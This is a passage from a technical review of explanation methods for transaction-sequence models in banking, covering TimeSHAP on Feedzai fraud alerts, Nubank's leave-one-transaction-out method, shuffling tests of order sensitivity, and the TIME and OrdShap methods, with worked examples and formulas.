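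*WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2023) objects that TimeSHAP assumes the earliest events matter least, which needn't be true. The objection is only partly fair, because the algorithm measures the combined contribution of the older events before merging them. If an early event has a large effect, the search continues past it. This takes more time, and the table shows that some histories kept more than 1,000 events.

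A subtler weakness is that the test uses only the block's total. If an old password change raises the score by 0.15 and an old identity check lowers it by 0.14, the block's value may be close to 0.01. The search then stops, and both events stay grouped in a block that seems irrelevant.

### Cell-level attribution

A cell-level explanation has to score every feature of every event, which for Feedzai means thousands of cells per history. TimeSHAP first computes the event-level and feature-level attributions and keeps the events and features whose absolute value exceeds a threshold, 0.1 in this case. Each cell where such an event meets such a feature becomes a part of its own. The remaining cells of each important event form one part, and so do the remaining cells of each important feature. The pruned block and everything else add two more. With E important events and F important features, the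 number of parts is

k = E·F + E + F + 2

Bento and colleagues give an example with 60 events and 10 features, in which two events and three features pass the threshold. This reduces the 600 cells to 13 parts, so all 2¹³ = 8,192 coalitions can be tried.

TimeSHAP uses the row and column scores only to choose cells, then measures each chosen cell directly. This avoids the false highlights of the faster version of temporal saliency rescaling, but TimeSHAP can still miss a cell. If a feature raises the model's score at one event and lowers it at another, the feature's total may fall below the threshold, and TimeSHAP then measures neither cell.

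### More than half of the score came from earlier events

Bento and colleagues applied TimeSHAP to the first alert in every sequence that had one. On average, the current transaction accounted for 41% of the score and the earlier events for 59%. In absolute terms, the current transaction contributed 0.28 and the four events before it between 0.03 and 0.13 each. Events more than five steps back averaged about zero, although many sequences had an influential event 5 to 20 steps back. The event just before the current transaction contributed only 0.06, less than the events on either side of it, because it was often a login, and logins usually contributed little.

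These averages are more reliable than a single explanation because random variation between runs largely evens out over many histories. But they cover only alerts, and the split between past and present could be quite different for an ordinary payment with a low score or a fraud the model missed. The averages also don't show whether the model uses the order of events, because a model that adds up suspicious events regardless of their order could produce the same 59%.

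Transaction type had the largest average contribution of any feature at 0.29, followed by event type (0.092), the client's age (0.090) and details of the internet address and location (0.03 to 0.08). Two account features and the type of security token lowered the score on average. The researchers find this plausible because those features relate to authentication.

Two features received an attribution of exactly zero in every sequence, and their values never changed in the raw data. Bento and colleagues present this as a sign that TimeSHAP helps with debugging. The zeros do help find useless columns, but they are not evidence of faithfulness. Switching off a constant feature replaces it with its average, which is the same value, so the input doesn't change and the attribution is zero for any model.

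### Two alerts

Sequence A has 47 events and a score of 0.57. Pruning merged the oldest 36. The current transfer received 0.36 and another transfer four events earlier received 0.17, while the three logins between them received almost nothing. The top features were the amount, a detail of the IP address and the client's age. The amount was unusually high, and that one cell out of more than 2,000 accounted for 0.21. The address detail had a value common in the data, but the researchers looked it up and found that the address belonged to a cloud hosting company, which fraud experts consider suspicious for a bank customer.

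Sequence B has 286 events and a score of 0.84, and pruning merged all but nine. The last five events were these:

| Position | Event | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | Enrollment | 0.48 |
| −3 | Login | 0.049 |
| −2 | Transfer | 0.089 |
| −1 | Transfer | 0.24 |
| 0 (current) | Transfer | 0.001 |

Fraud analysts know the pattern of enrollment, login and transaction from many stolen accounts, where the criminal changes the account's settings, logs in and starts to move money. The enrollment here also came from a location that the account had never used. These earlier events were apparently enough for the model to treat the account as stolen, so the current transfer added nothing. An analyst with this explanation would look at the enrollment first.

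A row-based explanation of the same alert would have been useless. As Bento and colleagues point out, it assigns 100% of its credit to the current transfer, but here that credit would probably cover only a tiny part of the 0.84. The rest would be in the starting value, which the method doesn't explain.

The highest cell-level score for B, 0.274, belongs to the enrollment's transaction type, which is odd because that field applies only to transactions and is empty for an enrollment. The model may have used the empty field as a sign that the event was not a transaction, in which case the field duplicates the event type. The score could also come from the baseline, because switching the cell off replaces the empty field with an average transaction type, which no enrollment in the training data had. The attribution alone doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and an analyst who read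 the cell literally would learn nothing about the fraud.

### Age and the bias audit

Both sequences belonged to older customers. After the high attributions to age, a bias audit found that the model had a higher false positive rate for older customers.

The attribution to age was a useful reason to run the audit, but the evidence about fairness comes from the audit itself, which compares alerts with outcomes for each age group and requires no attributions. A high attribution to age doesn't establish unfair treatment, because criminals do target older people more often and a model can use age without making more false accusations in one group. A model without an age field can also be unfair to older clients through features that correlate with age.

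Age is also one of the features for which TimeSHAP's calculation makes most sense, because switching it off gives the customer an average age throughout the history, and such a customer could well exist. Most other replacements produce less plausible histories.

### Trouble with the average event

With this mix of data, an average event is 70% login, 20% transaction and 10% enrollment, which no real event is. If logins and enrollments are counted as having an amount of zero, the average event's amount is a fifth of the average transaction's.

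Each event also carries the client's demographic data. Switching off one event in a 75-year-old's history therefore creates a customer whose age drops for one login and then returns to 75. Some of the credit given to that event may belong to age instead. Sequence B is slight evidence of this, because most of the credit for age there came from otherwise unimportant events.

Experiments on other models show how much the baseline can matter. Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025), in *TSHAP*, trained classifiers on 49 public time-series datasets and gave each of them a series of zeros, which many methods use as a stand-in for "no information". In 42 cases the classifier assigned it to a class with more than 95% confidence. They then wrote a simple model by hand, so that they knew the right attributions, and compared baselines using a similarity measure that is 1 for a perfect match:

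| Baseline | Similarity to the right attributions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | −0.17 | 0.06 s |
| Average of the training series | 0.71 | 0.06 s |
| Real training series, one at a time | 0.91 | 5.95 s |
| Series on the border between the classes | 0.91 | 0.07 s |

The average series is the closest equivalent to TimeSHAP's average event, and it did clearly worse than real series. But the comparison favours a baseline on the border between the classes, because Le Nguyen and Ifrim defined the right attributions relative to that border. The choice of baseline also depends on the question, since an analyst needs a normal history to explain why a transfer is more suspicious than a normal one, and a borderline case to explain what pushed it over the alert threshold. For a bank, real histories from the training data seem the safer choice in either case, though mixing events from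 two customers also creates unrealistic inputs.

The other support for TimeSHAP is that its results made sense to fraud analysts. Their agreement is reassuring about the model if the attributions are right, but it can't show that they are. Analysts expect a new device, a large amount and a strange location to matter, and a method that marked unusual values without using the model would meet those expectations. Bento and colleagues discuss two sequences in detail, both of which they chose themselves. They didn't check whether changing the top-ranked events moves the score more than changing others, and they didn't test TimeSHAP on a model where the correct attributions were already known.

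### Later Shapley methods and what they group

TimeSHAP merges only events that seem unimportant, while later methods group parts across the whole input, mainly because the number of coalitions depends on the number of parts.

WindowSHAP, by Nayebi and colleagues, cuts each variable's series into windows and computes one Shapley value per window. On hospital data with 120 hourly steps, merging ten steps at a time reduced computing time by 80% compared with KernelSHAP. One version begins with the whole series as a single window and halves any window whose value exceeds a threshold, which concentrates computation on the windows with large values. Like TimeSHAP's pruning, this version can overlook a window in which positive and negative effects cancel. *DynSurvX* (2026), a method for explaining survival predictions that doctors update as new measurements arrive, also assigns values to pairs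 of a feature and a time interval.

Le Nguyen and Ifrim simplify further by sliding one window along the series and treating everything outside it as the only other part. This gives the same two-part formula as TimeSHAP's pruning step. On their synthetic test, the method was more accurate than WindowSHAP with fixed windows and took 6 seconds instead of 534. On five real datasets, it also had the highest average faithfulness score, 0.213, compared with 0.194 for the sliding version of WindowSHAP and 0.027 for random attributions.

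Comparing each event with all the rest is faster, but it is less accurate when several events act together. Suppose a score rises by 0.8 only if an enrollment, a login and a transfer all occur. The ordinary Shapley value gives each event a third of the 0.8. The faster method still ranks the events correctly, but it gives each one half, so the values add up to 1.2 instead of 0.8.

Grouping inputs before the calculation can also give better answers than adding up small values afterwards. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) tested this on a model that detects cyberattacks on a water treatment plant from ten seconds of readings. Its method can group the readings by moment, sensor or plant stage. Of the 21 attacks the model detected, ShaTS ranked the attacked device first in 14 and the attacked stage first in 19. KernelSHAP, with its values added up by device or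 stage afterwards, ranked them first in 6 and 8. In one attack, ShaTS gave the right sensor 91.7% of the credit, while KernelSHAP gave it 17.8%.

Franco de la Peña and colleagues attribute the gap to the way grouping preserves dependence over time. Sampling probably explains part of it too, since KernelSHAP estimated 690 values from 3,428 coalitions, whereas ShaTS used 880 coalitions for each of its 44 sensor values. Either way, if a bank's analysts want to know whether the device or the location mattered, it is better to treat each as one part from the start than to add up thousands of noisy cell values.

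In *GroupSegment-SHAP*, Kim and Park (2026) derive the groups from the data. They put features that depend strongly on each other into one group, then cut each group's history wherever its distribution changes. They compared six Shapley methods on motion, power, heart and stock market data, giving each method the same number of model runs. For each method, they replaced the top-ranked cells with averages and measured how much the model's error grew. KernelSHAP came last on all four datasets. On the motion data, this measure was 0.52 for KernelSHAP, 2.29 for TimeSHAP and 3.96 for GroupSegment-SHAP. These results support the idea that KernelSHAP did poorly in the synthetic benchmarks partly because it treats every value as a separate part. In power forecasting, GroupSegment-SHAP was on average 3.4 times as fast as TimeSHAP.

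In a second test, Kim and Park planted signals in blocks of related features. GroupSegment-SHAP's overlap with the cells containing the signals was 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and TimeSHAP's was 0.08, no better than KernelSHAP's. TimeSHAP could hardly have scored well, because Kim and Park spread its event-level values evenly over all the features of an event. The blocks also had the same form as GroupSegment-SHAP's groups, which they acknowledge may favour their method.

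A test with a different planted signal produced the opposite result. In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) built a forecasting task in which one feature matters around time step 9 and another around step 17. GroupSegment-SHAP placed them at 13.0 and 11.5 because it could not separate features within a group. TempShap, which treats every cell as a separate part, placed them at 9.4 and 16.4. It restores the cells one at a time in random order, then in the reverse order, and averages the changes. A grouping works when it matches what the model relies on, but nobody knows in advance what a real fraud model relies on.

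TempShap explains the model's error, so it needs the true outcome and can't explain an alert while an analyst is still deciding. Computation is less of an obstacle. One ordering of the cells takes one run per cell plus one for the starting point. Feedzai's median history has about 6,000 cells, judging by the number in sequence A, so a pair of orderings would take about 12,000 runs, well below the 32,000 coalitions that Feedzai sampled.

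Zhao and colleagues also compared Shapley rankings of cells with the ranking from occlusion, which removes one cell at a time. They removed cells in ranked order and recorded how quickly the forecasts got worse. TempShap's ranking beat occlusion in 26 of 27 runs, and so did a version that used TimeSHAP's cells as parts. In both the ranking and the test, the researchers replaced each missing cell with an average value. When they instead used values that fitted the remaining data, the Shapley rankings lost their advantage.

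## Nubank's credit and behavior models: explaining a score by deleting transactions

Nubank scores more than 100 million customers with transformers. To explain a score, its data scientists delete one transaction from the customer's history, run the model again and record how far the score moves. This takes much less computation than TimeSHAP, which can need 32,000 model runs to explain one alert.

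### Transaction foundation models

A transaction foundation model is a transformer that a bank or card network pre-trains on raw payment histories, usually to predict what comes next. The bank or network then adapts the model to tasks such as credit scoring. Pre-training needs no labels, so it can use the histories of customers who never applied for a loan.

Braithwaite and colleagues describe Nubank's model, nuFormer, which turns each transaction into about a dozen tokens, the units a transformer processes. One token gives the sign of the amount, and another places its size in one of 21 ranges. Three more give the month, day and weekday, and the rest are pieces of the text description. The model takes up to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 160 transactions. After pre-training the model, the team trained it to predict whether a customer would be 65 days late on a payment six months later. The model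 also receives a table of 291 conventional features, such as credit bureau scores and average spending. Its AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks defaulters above other customers, was 1.25% higher than that of a tree model that used only the table.

Visa trained *TREASURE* on about six billion transactions from 30 million cardholders. The model predicts the details of the next transaction and, for the current one, network signals such as whether it will be declined. In offline tests, it beat Visa's production system at detecting abnormal behaviour by 111% on an internal measure that Visa does not disclose. Visa was still working toward full deployment when it published these results.

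Burakov (2026) points out in *EventGPT* that each institution has to train its own model because the model's vocabulary consists of that institution's event codes. His open model, trained on a public dataset of about 100,000 bank clients, is one of the few that outsiders can examine.

### Why Nubank set aside SHAP, LIME and gradients

Denis Reis explains Nubank's choice of method in a post on the company's blog. The post is undated, but Nubank's *Unlocking financial insights*, a page that lists the blog's posts, places it after one whose worked example uses the date 31 August 2025, so Reis probably published it in late 2025 or later. All his figures use synthesized data that imitate what the team observed on real histories, so they illustrate his claims but give outsiders no measurements to check.

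Reis found SHAP too slow but had no objection to what it computes. It works on any model, its values have a sign, and it can treat all the numbers that represent one transaction as a single part. Braithwaite and colleagues report that scoring more than 100 million customers takes about five hours on 60 GPUs, or about a hundredth of a second of GPU time per score. At that speed, 32,000 runs would take almost six minutes of GPU time for each customer.

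LIME also works on any model, but every explanation needs a new set of altered inputs and a new surrogate model, which is a simple formula fitted to the results. Reis adds that the surrogate is another approximation and that there is no obvious way to alter a transaction history.

Gradient methods are much faster but need access to the model's internals, which some of the models Nubank was trying out did not allow. One of these methods, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the score backwards through the network and also needs a separate rule for each type of layer. Nubank's models were changing quickly, so keeping such tools up to date was becoming too much work.

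The gradient results were also hard to use. A gradient method gives a separate attribution to each of the many numbers that represent a transaction. The team had to combine these into one value per transaction, and the schemes it liked best used absolute values. Suppose the attributions for one payment are +0.30, −0.25 and +0.02, and for another −0.30, +0.25 and −0.02. Both payments get 0.57, although the first raised the score by 0.07 and the second lowered it by the same amount. For integrated gradients, a plain sum would keep the sign and have a clear meaning, because the attributions add up to the change in the score. Reis doesn't explain why the team preferred absolute values.

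The gradient methods also gave high importance to the first and last transactions in a history, whatever those transactions were. Reis suspects this comes from how the model processes the structure of a sequence. nuFormer's design makes that plausible, because every later position can draw on the first transaction and the model computes its score from the final position. Both positions therefore have a special role, whichever payments occupy them. The gradients may correctly reflect how sensitive the output is to the numbers in those positions, but they would still mislead an analyst who wants to know whether the payment itself mattered.

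Deletion helps separate a payment's effect from the effect of its position. Deleting the first transaction moves the second into its place, so the special role is still filled and only the payment is gone. In Reis's illustration, deletion spreads the high-impact transactions much more evenly over the history, though recent ones still tend to have more effect. A benchmark at Capital One found no general tilt toward recent events. The more even spread in Reis's illustration fits the idea that the peaks at both ends came from position, though it isn't in itself evidence of accuracy.

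### Leave One Transaction Out

Reis calls the method Leave One Transaction Out, or LOTO. The value for transaction j is

φⱼ = f(x) − f(x without transaction j)

This is the occlusion formula, with deletion in place of a baseline.

In its local mode, LOTO explains one customer's score:

1. Run the model on the full history.
2. Delete one transaction and run the model again.
3. Subtract the new score from the original one.
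4. Put the transaction back and repeat with the next, to the end of the history.

A history of 160 transactions takes 161 runs, which use less than two seconds of GPU time at Nubank's speed. A plain gradient needs only one run, so Nubank reserves the local mode for close study of individual cases.

The global mode looks for patterns across many customers:

1. Choose one transaction at random from each customer's history.
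2. Delete it, run the model again and record the change in the score.
3. Average the changes by type of transaction, or fit a small decision tree that predicts the change from the features of the deleted transaction.

Reis calls the tree a meta-model because it describes the behaviour of another model. With hundreds of thousands or millions of customers, the tree can reveal general rules, for example that transactions of a certain type above a certain amount consistently lower the score. Nubank can also track these results over time. If one type of transaction becomes more or less important, customers may have changed how they use their accounts, and the model may need an update.

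These averages probably overstate the effect of deleting a typical transaction because of how the transactions were sampled. A transaction in a history of ten has a one-in-ten chance of selection, while one in a history of 160 has a one-in-160 chance. Short histories therefore supply far more than their share of the sample, and deleting one transaction probably matters more in a short history. Weighting each result by the length of the history would correct this.

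A local LOTO value is the exact effect of deleting one transaction, so it is the same on every run. This is an advantage over sampled Shapley values, because repeat runs of TimeSHAP on the same alert can differ considerably. But the effect of deleting one transaction may not be what the analyst wants to know.

### Deletion and replacement

TimeSHAP replaces an event with an average event, so the history keeps its length. LOTO deletes the event, which works because Nubank's models accept histories of varying length. Deletion removes the need to choose a baseline, which is especially useful with tokens because no token is the average of "July" and "November".

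Deletion compares a payment with no payment, while replacement compares it with an average one, so the results can have opposite signs. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.02 for every payment and by another 0.01 for every €100 spent. A €50 payment adds 0.025, so deletion gives it +0.025. An average payment of €250 would add 0.045, so replacement gives the €50 payment −0.02. Deletion seems better suited to answering a customer who asks what difference a payment made.

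Deleting a transaction can still produce an unrealistic input. Removing one month's salary makes a customer appear to spend money they never received, and removing one loan instalment makes them appear to have missed a payment. In a credit model, LOTO may therefore give an ordinary instalment a large value, because it measures the effect of missing that payment.

Long histories pose another problem because nuFormer has room for only about 160 transactions. If the software deletes a transaction before it cuts the history to length, an older transaction moves into the free space, and the change in the score reflects both the deletion and the addition. Braithwaite and colleagues found that one of Nubank's three data sources could reduce accuracy by pushing more useful transactions out of the window, so it matters which transaction fills the space. Cutting the history to length before deleting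 anything avoids the problem.

If someone deletes a payment only from the raw sequence, it still counts toward the customer's average spending in the table of conventional features, and LOTO understates its effect. The table has a lot of influence; in one of Nubank's experiments, a model with only the table did better than one with only the transactions. Reis mentions hybrid models but doesn't explain whether the team recalculates such features after a deletion.

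### What happens to positions and time gaps

Reis also doesn't discuss how a deletion affects the positions of the remaining events or the time between them. Positions are probably the smaller concern, because *TREASURE*, like nuFormer, has no position codes, and a shift by one place should rarely matter in a long history.

Time is more complicated because models record it in different ways. nuFormer uses calendar dates. Souza's *giving foundation models a notion of now* tested an alternative at Nubank that records each transaction's age on the date of the score. *TransactionGPT* and *TREASURE* take the time between transactions as an input. EventGPT adds up the stored gaps to work out each event's position in time.

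One of Souza's examples has subscription payments on 22 July and 22 August and a supermarket purchase on 30 August. If someone deletes the August subscription payment and changes nothing else, the record of the supermarket purchase is affected as follows:

| How the model records time | Before the deletion | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | 30 August | Still correct |
| Age on 31 August | One day or less | Still correct |
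| Time since the previous transaction | 8 days | Wrong, because the gap is now 39 days |
| Sum of the stored gaps | 39 days after the July payment | Wrong, because it moves to 8 days after the July payment |

The error in the last row moves every event after the deleted one, and the date of the score, 31 days closer to the July payment. Part of the LOTO value would then come from the shifted dates. Recalculating the next event's gap after each deletion fixes this.

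Even with correct dates, deleting a transaction leaves a longer gap, as if the customer had never made the payment. The LOTO value includes the effect of that gap on the model's output. Souza's tests suggest that this effect can matter, because a version with coarser age ranges for transactions one to two weeks old performed worse, and Souza points out that wide ranges blur the time between two transactions.

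The encoding matters most for the latest transaction. If someone deletes the purchase of 30 August, a model that receives only calendar dates gets a history that ends on 22 August, with no information about today's date. If the model receives ages, its input also shows that the customer has paid for nothing in more than a week. The same deletion can therefore affect the two models quite differently, even if both treat supermarket purchases alike.

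### When either of two events is enough

LOTO's main weakness is redundancy, where several events support the same prediction and the model needs only some of them. For example, suppose a history contains two password changes and a transfer, in the order P1, P2, T, and the model returns 0.9 if at least one password change comes before the transfer and 0.1 otherwise. Deleting either password change leaves the other, so the score stays at 0.9. Only deleting T lowers it to 0.1.

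| Method | P1 | P2 | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOTO | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

The events can be added in six different orders. Each password change completes the pattern in one of them, and the transfer completes it in the other four. Both rows add up to 0.8 before rounding, so checking the total would not reveal the problem.

An analyst relying on the LOTO result would conclude that the password changes were irrelevant, although the transfer would have scored 0.1 without them. A row-based method leads to the same mistake on Feedzai's model.

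Reis acknowledges that LOTO misses effects that depend on several transactions, such as a utility payment that means little alone but matters in combination with a large, unexpected cash withdrawal. This is less serious than redundancy, which can make events disappear from the explanation altogether. If the score rises only when the payment and the withdrawal are both present, both get a high value, as P and T did under occlusion in the first toy model. The analyst then knows to look at both but can't tell that the effect depends on the combination.

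Redundancy is probably common in credit histories because salaries, rent and subscriptions repeat every month. Suppose a customer's default risk is 0.5 with no salary deposits, and each deposit halves the gap between the risk and a minimum of 0.1. With five deposits the risk is 0.1125, and deleting one raises it to 0.125. Each deposit's LOTO score is therefore −0.0125. The five scores sum to −0.0625, but together the deposits lowered the risk by 0.3875, so the explanation misses about five-sixths of their effect. Each deposit's Shapley value would be −0.0775.

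The global mode doesn't solve this problem, since it also deletes only one transaction from each history. If most customers have regular salaries, the meta-model may make salary deposits appear to hardly matter.

Reis accepts the trade-off because LOTO is much simpler and needs much less computation, and he leaves interactions for future work. That is reasonable for scans of a million customers, but Nubank could run more deletions for a single case. Deleting each of the 12,720 pairs in a history of 160 transactions would take a little over two minutes of GPU time at Nubank's speed. This would show that deleting P1 and P2 together lowers the score by 0.8. Deleting all five salary deposits at once takes only one extra run.

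### Transactions a customer could stage

Nubank also uses LOTO to look for ways customers could manipulate its models. Reis is concerned about transactions that a malicious customer could easily produce to make the model's output unreasonably favourable. A customer might send money back and forth between two accounts to make it look like income. Before deploying a model, the team examines which transactions matter most to its predictions and considers whether someone could fake them. After deployment, the team monitors customers' behaviour for signs of such faking.

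Explaining the model's own behaviour is right for this purpose. If the model lowers a customer's estimated risk after a certain kind of deposit, it will also do so after a staged deposit with the same recorded features, even if genuine deposits of that kind are associated with reliable repayment.

But LOTO measures the effect of removing a transaction, while a manipulator adds one. In the salary example, deleting one of five deposits changes the risk by only 0.0125. For a customer with no deposits, adding one would lower the risk from 0.5 to 0.3, a change 16 times as large. A search based on deletions from regular earners' histories could therefore miss a very effective trick. Inserting a staged deposit into real histories and rerunning the model would test for it directly and, like the global mode, would take one extra run per customer.

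## Testing whether order matters: shuffled histories and OrdShap

TimeSHAP replaces events and Nubank's method deletes them, but both leave the remaining events in their original order, so neither can show that a score depends on that order. For example, the toy model returns 0.9 if the password change P comes before the transfer T. Reversing the history to T, L, P lowers the score to 0.1, and removing any of the events doesn't change it, so every ordinary Shapley value is 0. A customer who had only logged in three times would get the same explanation, even though the reversed history contains both events needed for an alert, in the wrong order.

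How much this matters depends on a model's *order sensitivity*, which is how much its output changes when the same events come in a different order. For most banking data that researchers have tested, the output changes surprisingly little.

### A network without access to order

The *EBES* benchmark of Osin and colleagues compares nine models on ten datasets. One model, a small network (an MLP), combines all of a customer's events into a single summary before predicting, so it has no access to their order. Three of the datasets contain customer transactions. MBD contains bank clients' transactions, and the task is to predict which of four banking products a client will buy in the coming month. Age contains card payments and Retail contains shop purchases, and the task for both is to assign the customer to one of four age groups. For contrast, the researchers also simulated a swinging pendulum,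 where the task is to estimate air resistance from observations made at irregular times.

| Dataset | Measure | Network without order | Best sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBD | AUC | 0.809 | 0.827 |
| Age | Accuracy | 0.581 | 0.634 |
| Retail | Accuracy | 0.526 | 0.553 |
| Pendulum | Accuracy | 0.186 | 0.777 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on MBD, about a quarter on Age and Retail, and 0.1 on the pendulum. Measured from there, the network without order achieved 94% of the best model's gain on MBD, 86% on Age and 90% on Retail, but only 13% on the pendulum. (The pendulum's 0.777 leaves out 4 of 20 training runs that failed to converge.)

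This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the remaining gap could also come from the sequence model's ability to combine events in more complicated ways than a simple summary allows.

### Shuffling the test data and retraining

Osin and colleagues therefore changed the data instead of the model. They trained each model on the original histories and tested it on histories in which every event except the last was shuffled. They also retrained the GRU, a plain recurrent network, without time information, once with events in order and once with events shuffled in both the training and test data. The table shows how its performance changed relative to the original score. BPI17 contains logs of loan negotiations, and the task is to predict whether the customer accepts the offer.

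| Dataset | Original score | Shuffled at test time only | Retrained without times | Retrained without times or order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBD | 0.827 | −0.10% | −0.89% | −0.96% |
| Age | 0.626 | −1.15% | −0.44% | +0.62% |
| Retail | 0.543 | −2.25% | 0.00% | +0.50% |
| BPI17 | 0.754 | −4.46% | 0.00% | −0.45% |
| Pendulum | 0.683 | −76.09% | −59.43% | −63.87% |

On Age, the GRU without times or order still had an accuracy of about 0.63, well above the small network's 0.581, so that lead can't come from order or dates. On MBD, the GRU kept a little over half of its lead. Most of these sequence models' gain over a simple summary seems to come from how they combine events.

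The loan logs show that the two kinds of test measure different things. Shuffling the test data lowered the trained model's score by 4.46%, but training a model without the order lowered the score by only 0.45%. The trained model relied on order even though it could have done almost as well without it. An explanation has to describe the model in use, so the test on the trained model should decide how to explain it.

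However, shuffling at test time can mislead if each event keeps its date. Osin and colleagues added the timestamps to the events before shuffling, so a model could in principle recover the original order from the dates. Their transformer scored 0.658 on the pendulum task, which is all about timing, and lost nothing when they shuffled the events. Its final version evidently had no position codes, so it could get the timing only from the timestamps. To find out what would happen if the same events had occurred in another order, a bank should leave the dates in place and redistribute the events among them.

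In a separate test on mTAND and PrimeNet, two models with special components for time, the researchers kept the order and replaced the timestamps with random ones. Performance fell by at most 0.72% on the three transaction datasets, but by 57% and 66% on the pendulum dataset.

Sensitivity to order also varies widely between models on the same data. When the Retail histories were shuffled, ConvTran and mTAND, both designed for time series, lost 29% and 28% of their accuracy. Both relied more on order than the GRU but were less accurate on the original histories. A bank can't conclude from the GRU's results that its own model is insensitive to order.

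### Other evidence, and the missing case of fraud

*How to model Human Actions distribution with Event Sequence Data* (Surkov, Osin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares authors with *EBES*, reports the perplexity of models that predict the type of the next event. Perplexity grows with a model's uncertainty about that event. Shuffling multiplied it by 1.02 on MBD, 1.08 on AlfaBattle (bank transactions), 1.24 on Age and 1.27 on Retail, compared with 5.09 for the letters in Shakespeare's plays and 13.00 for clicks on the shopping site Taobao. On MBD, about half of the events to be predicted are of the client's most frequent type, so there is little order to disturb.

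Surkov and colleagues also trained a network to predict only how often each event type would occur in the next 32 events. On all four transaction datasets, it beat the models that predicted events one by one, scoring 0.856 on MBD against their best of 0.776. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scoring ignored order and the network also beat those models on Shakespeare's text, where order clearly matters.

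Burakov compared a hand-built table of counts, amounts and days since certain events with the customer summaries from his EventGPT model. The table predicted MBD's product purchases better, with an average AUC of 0.808 against 0.787. Removing the days since the first and last transaction lowered the table's AUC by 0.009, so recency has some value. Combining the two rankings gave an AUC 0.014 to 0.017 higher than the table's alone, and between 0.007 and 0.016 of that gain came from EventGPT. The event sequence therefore holds some information that the table lacks, though Burakov didn't test whether that information lies in the order of events.

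*ETH-TraceBench* (2026) reports a similar result for Ethereum, a blockchain on which programs carry out financial transactions. A transformer classified transactions from the events that the programs recorded. Its F1 scores on two tasks were 0.943 and 0.947 with the events in their true order, and 0.953 and 0.948 with the events shuffled. But each sequence covers a single transaction, and a program's code largely determines the order of events within it, so knowing which events occurred may reveal most of their order.

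None of these datasets has fraud as its target. Age group is a stable trait, and knowing whether someone bought bread before or after petrol barely helps predict it. In account takeover, by contrast, changing a password and then moving money is more suspicious than doing the reverse. Fraud models are therefore probably more sensitive to order than models trained on these datasets. Bento and colleagues didn't shuffle the histories in Feedzai's data, so their results don't show whether this is true.

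Order could also be essential to some important alerts even if shuffling barely changes average performance. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 frauds can be detected only from the order of events. Without the order, a model would miss these 2% of frauds, which is a small drop overall, but an explanation of those 20 alerts that ignores order would leave out the reason for them. A bank should therefore record how much shuffling changes each individual score, as well as how much it changes the AUC.

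### TIME: separating recency from order

Shuffling a history can have a large effect on a model's score even if the model doesn't use order. Suppose a model counts the transfers among the last three events. Rearranging those three doesn't change the score, but shuffling a long history moves older events into the last three places and does change it. The effect then comes from the model's reliance on recent events.

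Sood and Craven (2021) address this in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*. Their method, TIME, finds the stretch of time that a model uses and then tests for order only within that stretch. It does this for one feature at a time, across a whole set of cases with known outcomes:

1. Swap the feature's entire series between cases and record how much the model's average error grows. This is the feature's total importance.
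2. Find the longest stretch at the start of the series that one can swap with little effect, using a binary search. Do the same at the end. What remains in the middle is the window the model uses.
3. Shuffle the feature's values within that window, separately for each case, and record how much the error grows.

A stretch counts as having little effect if its importance is below (1 − γ)/2 of the total. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 5% on each side. For the statistical test, Sood and Craven count how many shuffles leave the error no higher than it was originally:

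p = (number of such shuffles + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1)

With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. The method tests a window only if the feature matters, tests order only if the window matters, and corrects for the large number of tests.

Sood and Craven tested TIME on artificial models with known properties. Some models took the maximum or the average of the values in a window, which doesn't depend on order, and others used a weighted average, which does. In the 2022 version of the paper, they report that TIME found 93% of the relevant features in 100 such models, and that 3.7% of the features it reported were irrelevant. Among competing methods with a high detection rate, the best was one that permuted single time steps. It found 84% of the relevant features, and 16% of those it reported were irrelevant. TIME was less reliable at detecting whether order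 mattered inside the window than at detecting which features were important, partly because it never tests order for a feature it has missed.

They also applied TIME to an LSTM that predicts deaths in intensive care from 48 hours of data. Of the 76 features, 31 mattered to the model, nearly always in the most recent hours, and the order of values mattered for some of them. A model retrained on only those features and windows had an AUC of 0.835, close to the original 0.838. The AUC was 0.801 when the features and windows were chosen at random. This supports the choice of windows but doesn't test the findings about order, because retraining left the values within each window in their original order.

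TIME assumes series of equal length with regular, aligned time steps, which payment histories don't have. A bank could count events backwards from the current one, so that position 1 is always the latest event. It would also need to move whole events. Shuffling the amounts alone could put the price of a flight on a coffee purchase, and the model's error might grow because of that mismatch. Sood and Craven allow for joint permutations of related features, which would solve this problem. TIME describes a model's general behaviour, so it can't show whether order mattered for a particular alert.

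### OrdShap: a score for every event at every position

*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) extends the Shapley value to individual cases in which order may matter. It varies which events are present, as an ordinary Shapley calculation does, and also varies their positions in the sequence.

Its characteristic function, the score assigned to each combination, depends on a set S of events and an order σ of the full history:

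ω(S, σ) = f(history rearranged in order σ, with every event outside S replaced by the baseline)

If σ is the original order, this is the usual v(S). The calculation rearranges the full history before it hides any events. If it rearranged only the events in S, an event alone in S could not move, and the calculation would try some positions more often than others.

The attribution of event i at position ℓ, in a history of d events, is

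γᵢ,ℓ = Σ_S Σ_σ [ (|S| − 1)! · (d − |S|)! / ((d − 1)! · d!) ] · [ ω(S, σ) − ω(S without i, σ) ]

The sums run over all sets S that contain i and all orders σ that put i at position ℓ. The result is event i's ordinary Shapley value, averaged over all orders that put i at position ℓ. These averages form a matrix with one row per event and one column per position.

Two numbers summarize each row. The value score is the row's average and measures the event's contribution regardless of position. The position score is the slope of the straight line that best fits the row:

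βᵢ = Σ (ℓ − ℓ̄)(γᵢ,ℓ − γ̄ᵢ) / Σ (ℓ − ℓ̄)²

where ℓ̄ is the middle position and γ̄ᵢ the value score. A positive slope means that the event raises the output more when it comes later.

### The toy model in every order

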